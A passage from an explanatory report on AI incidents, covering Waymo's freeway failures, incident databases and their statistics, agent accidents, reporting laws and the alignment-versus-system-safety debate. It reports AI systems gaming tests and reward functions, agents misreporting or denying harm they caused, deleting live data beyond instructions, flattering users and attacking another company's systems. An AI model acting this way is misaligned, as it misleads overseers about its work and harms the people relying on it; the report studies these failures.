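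The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, and the DMV has set no end date. This could take a while, because to be 95% confident that its cars fail at fewer than 1% of closures, Waymo would need them to get through about 300 different closures without a failure. The closures must differ because repeated success at one is little evidence of success at others. Waymo can collect some of the evidence it needs during the ban, since it is still testing on freeways outside California with specialists behind the wheel.

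### Whether earlier fixes worked

Waymo's cars were already carrying passengers when the company had to fix how they handled school buses, flooded roads and, later, roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns school buses, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns flooded roads.

| Failure | Fix | What happened later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again too soon | Software update, by December 2025 | Failures to yield to school buses in Austin were still drawing regulators' attention in November 2026 |
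| Cars could slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road without stopping | Tighter weather limits and updated maps, by 20 April 2026 | Waymo suspended service in four cities in May |
| Cars entered freeway construction zones | New software, new operating procedures and more remote help, by 29 June 2026 | Three cars entered a closure in November |

SFist (2026) attributes the May suspension to extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) mentions the scrutiny over school buses.

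This is not a good record, but the fixes may still have helped. The construction-zone update may have kept cars out of most closures and missed a few. Checking this would require knowing how many closures the cars passed before and after the update. Shared software can also be fixed quickly. Waymo updated its whole driverless fleet in two weeks, faster than anyone could retrain thousands of human drivers.

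Each kind of fix has a weakness. To improve the models, engineers need examples of the condition. Maps can include roadworks that an agency announces in advance, but not a lane that police closed ten minutes ago. Remote help is useful when one car needs it, but the blackout showed that it can run short when many cars need it at once. Operating limits are the most dependable, because a car that stays off freeways cannot enter a freeway construction zone. But limits that apply only in bad weather depend on someone recognising the weather in time, and Waymo had already tightened its weather limits a month before it suspended service in those four cities.

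Waymo's fix for dark signals is harder to judge, because only another large blackout would test it fully. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had called for emergency plans that assume the fixes will sometimes fail, with remote workers overwhelmed, communications down and stalled cars blocking the roads. They want local officials involved as well as the companies and regulators, because a city's police and fire crews have to get past the stalled cars.

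## What incident records can and cannot show

Researchers can compare Waymo's cars with human drivers because Waymo publishes its mileage and federal rules require it to report crashes. Outsiders don't know how much most AI systems are used, and nobody has to report when those systems fail. Anyone estimating how often AI causes harm therefore depends on incident databases, which draw mostly on news stories, lawsuits and published research. These databases hold a lot of useful evidence, but people tend to quote the least informative part, the annual number of incidents.

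### The main databases

The AI Incident Database is an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Human editors review each submission. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news stories in many languages. It found 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. In total, the OECD lists about 17,600 incidents and hazards, which are events that could have led to harm.

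MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to label the AI Incident Database's records by cause, type of harm and severity, but adds no incidents of its own. Severity is hard to judge, even for experts. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two experts separately rated the same 10 incidents. Their agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Several models matched the ratings the experts settled on after discussion at least as closely as the experts had first matched each other, but the experts' initial agreement was weak. A chart showing that severe incidents are becoming more common would depend on ratings of this kind.

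*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower collection of 487 records, mainly about AI agents, from 2022 to early September 2026. Every record needs a source and a supporting quotation, and the registry separates actual harm from demonstrations that harm is possible. It leaves out deepfakes and scoring formulas, so the hospital algorithm would not qualify. The team's employer sells security products for agents, which they acknowledge as a conflict of interest.

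### The mix of harms

In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) sorts the 148 records that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026. Atherton sorted the 109 records added in the previous three months in much the same way.

| Kind of harm | Added February to April | Added May to July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scams and fraud | 22 | 27 |
| Political misinformation and influence | 16 | 25 |
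| Errors in court filings, policy papers and journalism | 10 | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 18 |
| Misuse of identity, likeness or private data | 12 | 12 |
| Fake sexual images and sexual harassment | 11 | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, delusions or violence | 9 | 11 |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
| Decisions by police and other institutions | 7 | 8 |
| Pricing, hiring, gambling and profiling | 3 | 5 |

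Fraud is the largest group in both batches. Typical cases include a cloned voice used to fake a kidnapping and an invented celebrity endorsement for a miracle cream. The agent cases in the earlier batch include the PocketOS deletion, Amazon's Kiro outage and the loss of Grigorev's course data. The later batch probably understates agent incidents, because the editors processed several from late July after the cut-off.

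The table partly shows which harms people notice. Fraud victims know that they have lost money and often tell the police. Specification gaming has no group of its own in the table. When a coding agent cheats on a test, there is usually no victim to complain and no news story. The hospital algorithm's bias was also hard to see, since no patient could have known that a sicker person had the same score.

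### Why a rising count need not mean rising risk

Suppose that people give AI agents 10 million tasks one year and 40 million the next, while recorded incidents double.

| | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 10 million | 40 million |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Incidents per million tasks | 10 | 5 |

The number of incidents can double while the rate per task halves, if agents do four times as many tasks. The total matters because twice as many incidents can mean twice as many victims, but someone deciding whether to give an agent a task needs the rate.

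Even the rate in the table covers only recorded incidents. If N is the number of tasks, h is the chance that a task causes harm, and r is the chance that a harm gets into the database, then

recorded incidents = N × h × r.

In the example, N quadrupled and the total doubled, so h × r must have halved. If r stayed the same, tasks became half as dangerous. If r doubled because journalists took more interest in AI, tasks became a quarter as dangerous. But if r fell to a quarter, perhaps because journalists stopped covering incidents like deleted databases, tasks became twice as dangerous. The count is consistent with all three possibilities, and for real AI systems outsiders know neither N nor r.

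The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This suggests that some of the growth in its incident count comes from heavier coverage of AI in general. The falling share doesn't show that AI is getting safer, because more stories about AI companies' stock prices would also lower it.

How fast the AI Incident Database grows also depends on how fast its editors work. They added 108 records from November 2025 to January 2026, according to Atherton, then 109 and 148 in the next two quarters. The events are often much older than the records. Only about a third of the first 122 records in the latest batch describe events from May to July 2026, and one concerns a wrongful arrest in 2021. Past totals keep changing as editors add old cases, so the most recent year is always incomplete.

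Editors sometimes collect many related cases at once. After seeing reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, one editor, Atherton, worked backwards through the local press to find earlier cases, so 14 of the 25 political records in the latest batch concern Kosovo. The search improved a database that leans heavily towards English-language news, but the count doesn't show whether political fakes became more common that summer.

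Definitions of an incident also differ. In February 2026 an AI-generated sepsis alert reportedly led staff towards giving a dialysis patient fluids that might have been harmful, and a clinician stepped in. The AI Incident Database includes near misses like this. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the OECD's definition requires actual harm. They also found no agreed rule for deciding when repeated failures count as one incident. A single fake picture of a missing dog adds one to the total. So does a record covering Waymo's entries into closed construction zones in both Arizona and California, and another covering more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake.

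### How the choice of sources changes the result

Percentages can mislead as much as totals. In the Agent Incident Registry, 336 records describe a generative AI system that took some action itself, and 81 of these (24%) involved real harm. That percentage depends mainly on how the cases became public, so it does not show that most agent failures are harmless.

| How the case became public | Records | With real harm | Share |
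| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone observed an attack or attempted attack | 56 | 44 | 79% |
| The system failed without an attacker | 38 | 34 | 89% |
| Someone reported a security flaw to the vendor | 164 | 2 | 1% |
| Researchers demonstrated an attack | 78 | 1 | 1% |
| All | 336 | 81 | 24% |

The overall share of records with real harm is a weighted average, Σ (nᵢ/N)sᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of records in each row, sᵢ is the share of those records with real harm, and N is the total number of records. The last two groups make up 72% of the records and almost never involve real harm, so they lower the average. If researchers had published half as many flaws and demonstrations, the overall share would have been about 37%, even if agents had behaved the same way.

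A few prolific sources also lower the share of records that involve real harm. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Without them, the share rises from 24% to 31%. Without the ten largest sources, it is 40%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the 24% figure describes their collection, not the risk of using an agent.

The same problem can create a false pattern. Real harm appears in 8% of the records about assistants, which do little without a user, and in 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. The gap is wide largely because most of the assistant cases are flaws that researchers found, while most of the autonomous cases are attacks or accidents that happened. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in the full catalogue the same mix of sources, the figures became 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems.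 Autonomy may still be dangerous, but these records can't show whether it is.

### The growth in accidents without an attacker

Wang and colleagues built a catalogue of agent incidents for their replications. Among incidents that met their criteria, those without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, about a sevenfold increase in the monthly rate.

Some of this may come from how the team searched and what people chose to report. Web searches run in 2026 probably find recent stories more easily than older ones. After the Replit deletion in July 2025, journalists also knew that an agent destroying a database made a good story. The catalogue's totals imply that about 27 of the 90 incidents without an attacker came from companies' reports on their own tests, so a developer that publishes more about its testing adds to the count.

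However, better searching and wider interest in AI should also have turned up more attacks, and recorded attacks rose only from 50 to 59, so something seems to have changed for accidents in particular. This is most likely because many more people now let agents work on real files and accounts, though the press may also have become especially interested in agents' mistakes. Neither explanation would mean that a given task had become riskier.

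### The Swedish television season

A database can also include incidents wrongly attributed to AI. On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start on 22 November. Its unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the show.

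Other outlets picked up the story within hours. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, blamed an AI agent in the headline, although the broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed only a "technical breakdown". Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) called the claim disputed.

TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no AI agent had acted independently and that the main problem was a failed backup. Landymore (2026) noted in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that this did not quite rule out AI. Five days after the first story, Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 had investigated and found human error, with no AI involved. Mastiff still had the raw footage but had to edit the season again.

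TV4 was not fully independent, because it was investigating its own supplier, but its finding is better evidence than claims from unnamed sources. If TV4 had not investigated, people would probably still take the story for a typical agent accident, since it closely resembles the PocketOS case.

Mistakes this complete seem to be rare. When Wang and colleagues checked their 253 reports against more detailed sources, they confirmed 168 and corrected details in 76, usually a number, a date or a model's name. They could not confirm seven. The other two, including the Swedish case, conflicted with the more detailed source. But that source was sometimes the victim's own account, which can also be wrong about the cause.

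Errors that understate AI's role are harder to find than errors that exaggerate it. If a company never mentions that an agent caused an outage, the outage won't appear in any of these databases. Reporters have reasons to play up AI's role, but companies can also have reasons to play it down, as Amazon's account of the Kiro outage shows.

### What the records do support

A single well-documented incident proves that a failure can happen. Human-level AI does not yet exist, so every genuine record describes harm that occurred without it. For someone who doubts that such AI will arrive, that fact matters more than whether a year had 233 incidents or 362.

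The databases also help with the last step of the independence test, which is to look for a simpler system that caused the same harm. In January 2026, a navigation system reportedly sent a double-decker bus to a low bridge in Washington state, injuring seven people. The following month, satellite navigation sent an Amazon delivery van onto tidal flats in Essex, where it got stuck. Both failures occurred in conditions the software did not handle, and neither required anything close to general intelligence.

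Records are weaker evidence of causes. A news story may establish that an agent deleted a folder but omit the agent's instructions, its earlier conversation or even the model's name. In the Agent Incident Registry, 390 of the 487 records have no information about whether safeguards worked. Wang and colleagues initially failed to reproduce the harm in 51 replications, and in 11 of these the report had left out a necessary detail about the product. Some products, for example, automatically load images in an agent's reply, which can send private data to an attacker.

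An agent's own account often can't fill gaps in the incident record. In 77 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 136 harmful sessions, its final message left out or denied the harm.

Incident records are especially useful for finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents, all of which use prompt injection. The registry includes 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. An agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still delete a customer's database while trying to fix a login problem.

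This conclusion holds however common such failures are, because one documented accident is enough to show that a test is missing. Further accidents of the same kind can only make adding the test more urgent. But developers can't use the registry to decide which missing test to write first, because that depends on how often each failure happens, which the registry doesn't show.

### How harmful systems get stopped

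Incident records can also show what happened after the harm began. For *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), two language models from different developers independently coded about 1,400 incidents. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, nobody stopped the system.

Among the incidents that someone could have stopped, those involving false information, economic harm or harm to society usually lacked a legal or institutional means of stopping them, such as the authority to order a halt. Those involving physical harm or AI agents usually lacked the technical means. Perez also surveyed 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could restart.

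The 80% figure probably overstates how often people fail to stop harmful AI in general. When an engineer notices an agent doing something odd and shuts it down, the incident rarely makes the news. Some reports may also leave out that someone stopped the AI. The difference between types of harm is more informative, though selective reporting could affect it too.

Stopping an AI system is harder than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it temporarily withdrew both models from everyone. In July, Hugging Face stopped an attack on its systems without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later.

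Some accidents happen too fast for even a perfect off switch to prevent them. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so prevention and backups mattered more than the ability to intervene. An off switch would be more useful when a chatbot flatters its users for days or a fleet of cars keeps entering closed lanes.

### Reporting rules

Mandatory reporting could make the records less dependent on the press. Sidhu and colleagues describe the main rules as of mid-2026. The EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents" with high-risk systems, and California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents" with the most advanced models.

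| Law | What a company must report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU AI Act | A death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act | Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

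The EU's duties take effect in stages, so a rule in the Act may not bind companies yet. California's definition covers a few extreme events, such as harm from a catastrophic risk, or death or injury caused by losing control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York has adopted the same definition.

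These thresholds would miss most of the cases described so far. The database deletions and the construction-zone entries did not kill or seriously injure anyone. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify. California excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, so the exclusion might not apply. A biased hospital algorithm might count as a breach of fundamental rights in the EU, but only after someone discovered the bias.

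Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss. This would help regulators notice small harms that add up, but it could also give regulators more reports than they can review. Companies would still be able to report only the problems they detect. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents.

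High-risk industries such as aviation collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely used equivalent. NASA runs a voluntary reporting system for aviation and warns that its reports cannot show how often problems occur or establish a reliable trend. A similar system for AI would have the same weakness unless developers also published how much people use their products.

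## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Every harm on record happened without human-level AI, so it is more informative to compare the cases by how simple a system could cause the same kind of harm.

| System | What went wrong | Ability the harm needed | Simpler system with a similar failure | Did anyone intend harm? | Could people undo the damage? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
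| Hospital algorithm | It ranked patients by cost and passed over sicker ones | Forecasting bills | A clerk ranking patients by last year's spending | No | Only for future patients |
| Coding agents working to tests | They passed the tests without doing the task | Writing code and retrying | A 1998 program that exploited a flight simulator | No | Yes, once someone noticed |
| Coding agents with live access | They deleted production data | Running commands | A small 2024 model that repeated a mistaken payment | No | Mostly, from backups |
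| ChatGPT's April 2025 update | It flattered users and encouraged rash decisions | Fluent conversation | A feed that ranks posts by engagement | No | OpenAI withdrew the update, but users had already had its advice |
| AWS's DNS automation | It erased a record that many services relied on | Copying and deleting records | A chemical plant's control program | No | Yes, after more than 14 hours |
| Waymo's cars | They blocked streets and entered closed lanes | Driving in ordinary conditions | Satellite navigation that sent a van onto tidal flats | No | The jams cleared, but a crash could have done lasting harm |

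None of these harms required anything close to human-level AI, though some of the comparisons are stronger than others. The 1998 program is a real system that did much the same thing as the coding agents. The clerk is imaginary, and an engagement feed involves the same incentive as the chatbot but cannot write a flattering reply. Nobody intended harm in any of the six cases, but that partly reflects which cases are in the table. It leaves out fraud with cloned voices, for example, where the harm is clearly intended.

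### What the cases share

In each case, a target, rule or instruction left out something important. The hospital's target left out care that patients had missed, and AWS's rules did not allow for a program running very late. The Replit deletion fits this pattern less well because the instruction to change nothing was clear, though it did not mention that a test could reach live data.

Each system also had enough access or reach for the omission to matter. Cheating on tests has probably done the least damage of the six cases, because the faulty code often doesn't reach users, whereas the flattering update went to a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

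The people in charge were also slow to notice the error or had trouble reversing it. A rough measure of damage is

damage = people affected per day × days until someone fixes the problem.

By this measure, a scoring formula that wrongs 100 people a day for five years does more damage (182,500 person-days) than an outage that affects a million people for four hours (about 167,000). Yet the outage would lead the news, while the formula might never appear in an incident database. A system's ability is not in the equation, but it affects the first term because it influences how much access people grant the system.

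All six systems failed, so the table cannot show how often systems with the same weaknesses work well. Controlled comparisons are better evidence. When Obermeyer's team changed only the hospital model's target, the model selected different patients. Agents almost stopped causing the harm when Wang's team removed only the hazard. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on the AWS outage or Waymo's failures.

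### Where they differ

Unlike the hospital model, coding agents can search for ways around their targets. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature separately, but not the tests that used the features together. Nearly all the agents' programs passed the visible tests, but many failed the hidden ones. Letting the agents search for longer did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden results, and the worst gaps often grew. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up the answers to the visible tests.

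The victims also differ. Patients, road workers and a car-rental firm's customers are bystanders, who can complain if they find out what happened. A flattering chatbot harms the same users who judge it, so asking them whether they are satisfied is a poor way to find the problem.

Finally, the cases differ in how many users a single failure affects. An agent deletes one company's database, whereas an AWS fault or a bad ChatGPT update reaches everyone who uses the service. Engineers often respond by adding backup parts, but *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that this is one of the least effective ways to make a system safe. Added safety features can also cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of metal added for safety broke off inside a reactor in Michigan and blocked the coolant, which caused part of the core to melt.

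They prefer to loosen the connections between parts. Air traffic control does this by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft well apart, so that controllers have time to correct a mistake. They also think Perrow was too pessimistic in calling accidents inevitable, because he considered only backups as a remedy. A driverless fleet could loosen its connections by updating a few cars at a time. That would contain a fault in new software, but it would not help in a blackout, when every car faces the same conditions.

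### How greater capability changes each problem

More capable systems should misread instructions less often. In SpecBench, stronger models did better on the hidden tests, which suggests they better understood what the specification required. The newest model in Wang's replications also did better, although some agents there went ahead even after a warning about the danger.

Making a system more capable does little to fix a wrong target or excessive permissions. A model that predicted medical bills perfectly would still rank patients by their bills, and an access token that can delete everything is dangerous whoever holds it. Unlike a scoring formula, a very capable agent might question the target or decline to use the token.

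The effect of greater capability on loophole-finding is harder to predict. Stronger models generally cheated more in ImpossibleBench, but in SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on the visible and hidden tests. The two results may be compatible, because honest success is impossible in ImpossibleBench but possible in SpecBench. Suppose a model cheats only when it cannot solve a task honestly. If s is its chance of solving the task and g is its chance of cheating when it can't, it cheats at a rate of (1 − s)g. In ImpossibleBench, s is zero, so the rate is g. In SpecBench, a stronger model could have a higher g and still cheat less often if its s is high enough.

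| Model | s | g | Cheating on solvable tasks | Cheating on impossible tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 10% | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| Middling | 40% | 70% | 42% | 70% |
| Strong | 90% | 90% | 9% | 90% |

The strong model, though the best at cheating, seldom needs to cheat, and the weak model seldom can even though it often needs to. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gives some evidence for the lower end of this pattern. A model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up cheating at a rate of only 8%, compared with 45% to 50% for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

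If this is right, cheating could fall as models improve and then rise again as people give them harder work. In SpecBench, the gap near the top of the range grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size predicted the gap only roughly. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad, because an agent that honestly tries to build a database but does it badly would also pass the simple tests and fail the combined ones.

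Training matters too, as the low cheating rates of newer Claude models show. The amount of reasoning a model does might also matter. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of six models, and all six gamed their tasks more often at the high setting than at the low one. But the difference was within the margin of error for three models, and every model had at least one task where more reasoning reduced gaming.

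More capable models are probably also more persuasive, but the measured gain from larger models is small, and people's limited attention restricts the effect outside experiments. Wider deployment may matter more, because heavier use could increase the total harm even from problems that capability does not otherwise affect.

Much of this evidence is thin. Models that differ in ability usually differ in training as well, so comparisons between them rarely isolate the effect of capability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades studies of reward hacking on how well their methods support their conclusions. It rates a study of reasoning models by Bondarenko and colleagues as measuring the right thing reasonably well, but is cautious about whether the results apply elsewhere. In another experiment, models trained on a series of increasingly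 gameable tasks rewrote their own reward functions less than 1% of the time, after training that might never arise naturally. Further training did not eliminate the behaviour.

### Are these alignment problems?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. A sceptic could say that the six cases are ordinary software faults and management failures, and that calling them alignment problems adds nothing.

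*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) makes a version of this argument by comparing three of the problems that Amodei and Olah's team listed in 2016 with real failures. Its examples of unsafe exploration, which is harm caused while a system learns, are two fatal crashes. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that the system did not detect, and the driver had relied on the system too much. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The software had failed to identify her, but the safety driver was also looking at a phone, and managers who could have checked on drivers rarely did.

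Raji and Dobbe illustrate harmful side effects with Netflix, which faced a lawsuit over the privacy of subscribers' viewing records after a contest to improve its recommendations. They point out that a company may knowingly accept harm to others because its product benefits, which is hard to call an accident. They use IBM's Watson to illustrate the problem of supervision that takes too many resources to apply often. A Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years on a Watson tool that learned from guidelines and journal articles because it could not use patient records. Its advice was often too general to help doctors.

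They conclude that the reported causes of such failures are hardly ever technical malfunctions, but rather the way people, organisations and software interact. That seems too strong for the two crashes, since better software would probably have prevented both deaths. They also write that investigators named Uber's poor safety culture as the official cause. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives a more careful account, in which the driver's role was the probable cause and Uber's safety culture contributed. Still, an engineer who looked only at the software would have missed the human and organisational causes.

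Dobbe draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped found the field of system safety. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, she describes an accident at a chemical plant in England. Programmers had been told that if anything went wrong, the computer should sound an alarm and leave the controls as they were. One day a gearbox ran low on oil when catalyst had just entered the reactor and the computer had just begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and left the water running slowly. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the air.

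Every part had worked as specified, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the accident. In Leveson's view, accidents happen when nothing enforces the necessary limits on how parts interact. The plant needed a rule that catalyst must never enter without enough cooling. Safety is therefore a property of the whole system, so it makes no sense to call a valve or a program safe by itself.

Leveson argues that a controller needs an accurate model of the system it controls, and that accidents often follow when the model does not match the system. The AWS outage fits this account almost exactly, because the slow Enactor relied on an outdated check.

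More recent work applies the same reasoning to alignment. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that a reliable model is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but pilots cope because they get updates and train for sudden changes. An accurate face-recognition system can help someone persecute a minority. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, classify alignment as an attempt to improve one component of a system, and reject the idea that AI is so new that engineers must reinvent safety. They treat the hospital algorithm as a failure of risk perception, because its developers worried about bias but did not see that their proxy concealed it.

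The main reply is that learned systems can't be checked the way engineers normally check components, which is to write down what each part should do and then verify that it does it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a learned component has training examples in place of a written specification. The examples can never cover every case, since there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels. One system that was supposed to distinguish bears from dogs had learned to rely on snow in the background, and a reviewer could not have found this by reading its rules because no engineer had written one about snow.

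Engineers can add a detector for unfamiliar conditions, but they can rely on its measured accuracy only if the surprises they tested resemble the ones to come. The National Academies point out that nobody can check this before deployment. Agents that choose their own actions are even harder to verify. An agent with 50 possible commands can combine them into about 10¹⁷ different ten-step sequences, far too many to inspect.

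Unlike an ordinary bug, learned behaviour can also spread from one kind of task to another. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites an Anthropic study that found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks could also become deceptive and do something like sabotage in some other tests. The faulty rule at AWS caused failures in other services, but it did not change how their programs behaved in unrelated situations.

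Leveson also thinks that checking each component is not enough, so this reply does not refute her. Her method is to identify the accidents engineers want to prevent, then work out which limits would prevent them. For example, an engineer can deny an agent's credentials access to live data without predicting any of its 10¹⁷ possible command sequences. Such a limit is harder to write for flattery, because the same warm response could be kind to one user and dangerous to another.

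People who work on system safety largely accept that their methods need additions. Dobbe calls it naive to expect them to transfer easily to AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) notes that engineers have traditionally used Leveson's hazard analysis where people agree on what is unsafe, such as a plane that could crash. *The Safety of Autonomy* concludes that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems but need extra methods for machine learning. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses Leveson's approach to study loss of control over AI, but treats controlling a superintelligence as a different challenge from controlling a powerful human organisation.

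Dobbe goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because a system meant for every purpose has no definite context in which to judge its safety. He suggests using simpler models where safety is critical, which is good advice for a power station but does not help much with a chatbot that people already use for many different tasks.

The word "alignment" seems most useful when fixing the problem means changing what a system learned to pursue. It adds nothing to an explanation of the AWS outage, and "wrong target" describes the hospital algorithm's problem just as clearly. The database deletions were mostly about permissions, and Waymo's failures were mostly about unfamiliar conditions. But nobody instructed coding agents to cheat or ChatGPT to flatter people. Developers have to find out which rewards produced that behaviour and change them, and alignment researchers study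 how to do this. Institutions still matter in these cases, because people decide whether to release the model.

Part of the dispute may persist because the researchers involved seldom discuss each other's work. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify 3,555 papers from AI safety and from AI ethics, which has more often studied how AI harms people through institutions. They found that 95.4% of the papers did not engage substantively with the other field, 32 mainly attacked it, and 59 tried to bring the two fields' concerns together.

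## How research priorities should change if human-level AI is unlikely

AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely engage with each other's work, but they compete for the same funding and public attention. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see much of the tension between the two fields as a struggle over these resources. Forecasts about human-level AI affect who should get the resources, because some research is useful only if such AI arrives. But "unlikely" can mean anything from "not this decade" to "never", and the right response depends on which is meant.

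### What the doubters expect

Gary Marcus remained skeptical about current AI in 2026. In December, less than three weeks after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he told a conference in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027 and that current systems lacked reliability and deep understanding, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. A month earlier, in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), he conceded that reliability might be improving but doubted that it would do so fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars invested. That is partly an argument about whether investors will profit, which is a separate question from what AI will be able to do. Britain's railways were built even though many of their investors lost their savings in the 1840s.

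Despite his doubts, Marcus is still concerned about harm. *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026) lists fake pornography, phishing, disinformation, surveillance and a wave of hacking in October.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his collaborator Sayash Kapoor expect AI to keep improving quickly and society to change slowly, because organisations, laws and habits take time to adapt. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" despite how much both changed the world. People often count the pair among the sceptics, but "We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers in July. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026)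 described a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have shifted their position a little. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they wrote that their reasoning would hold even if AI began to improve itself. By July 2026, Narayanan was saying that it held unless something like self-improvement made AI's future effects very different from its past ones, though he was not very worried about that possibility.

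The best-known surveys of researchers predate this year's results. In one for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, though some of them may expect another method to succeed. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, but by 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

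Other forecasters expect much faster progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI would enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. Expectations have also shifted in both directions. Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026*, an investor's account from late 2025, reported that Silicon Valley had gone from talking about AGI in 2027 to talking about the 2030s at the earliest. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the year's progress in software engineering, and within about two months she judged her forecasts much too conservative.

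Governments have mostly not taken a position on whether human-level AI is likely. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) set out four scenarios for the OECD, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They gave no probabilities and found the evidence too weak to rule out any of the four. In their stalled scenario, AI in 2030 can do tasks that take people hours, and in the slower one, hours or days. Their evidence ends in October 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on METR's software tasks the following winter. If progress stopped today, the result would therefore look more like their slower scenario, at least for software.

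A doubter can therefore defend a low probability of human-level AI in the next few years. A probability close to zero is much harder to defend, because it requires more confidence than the experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted had in any forecast.

### "Later" and "never"

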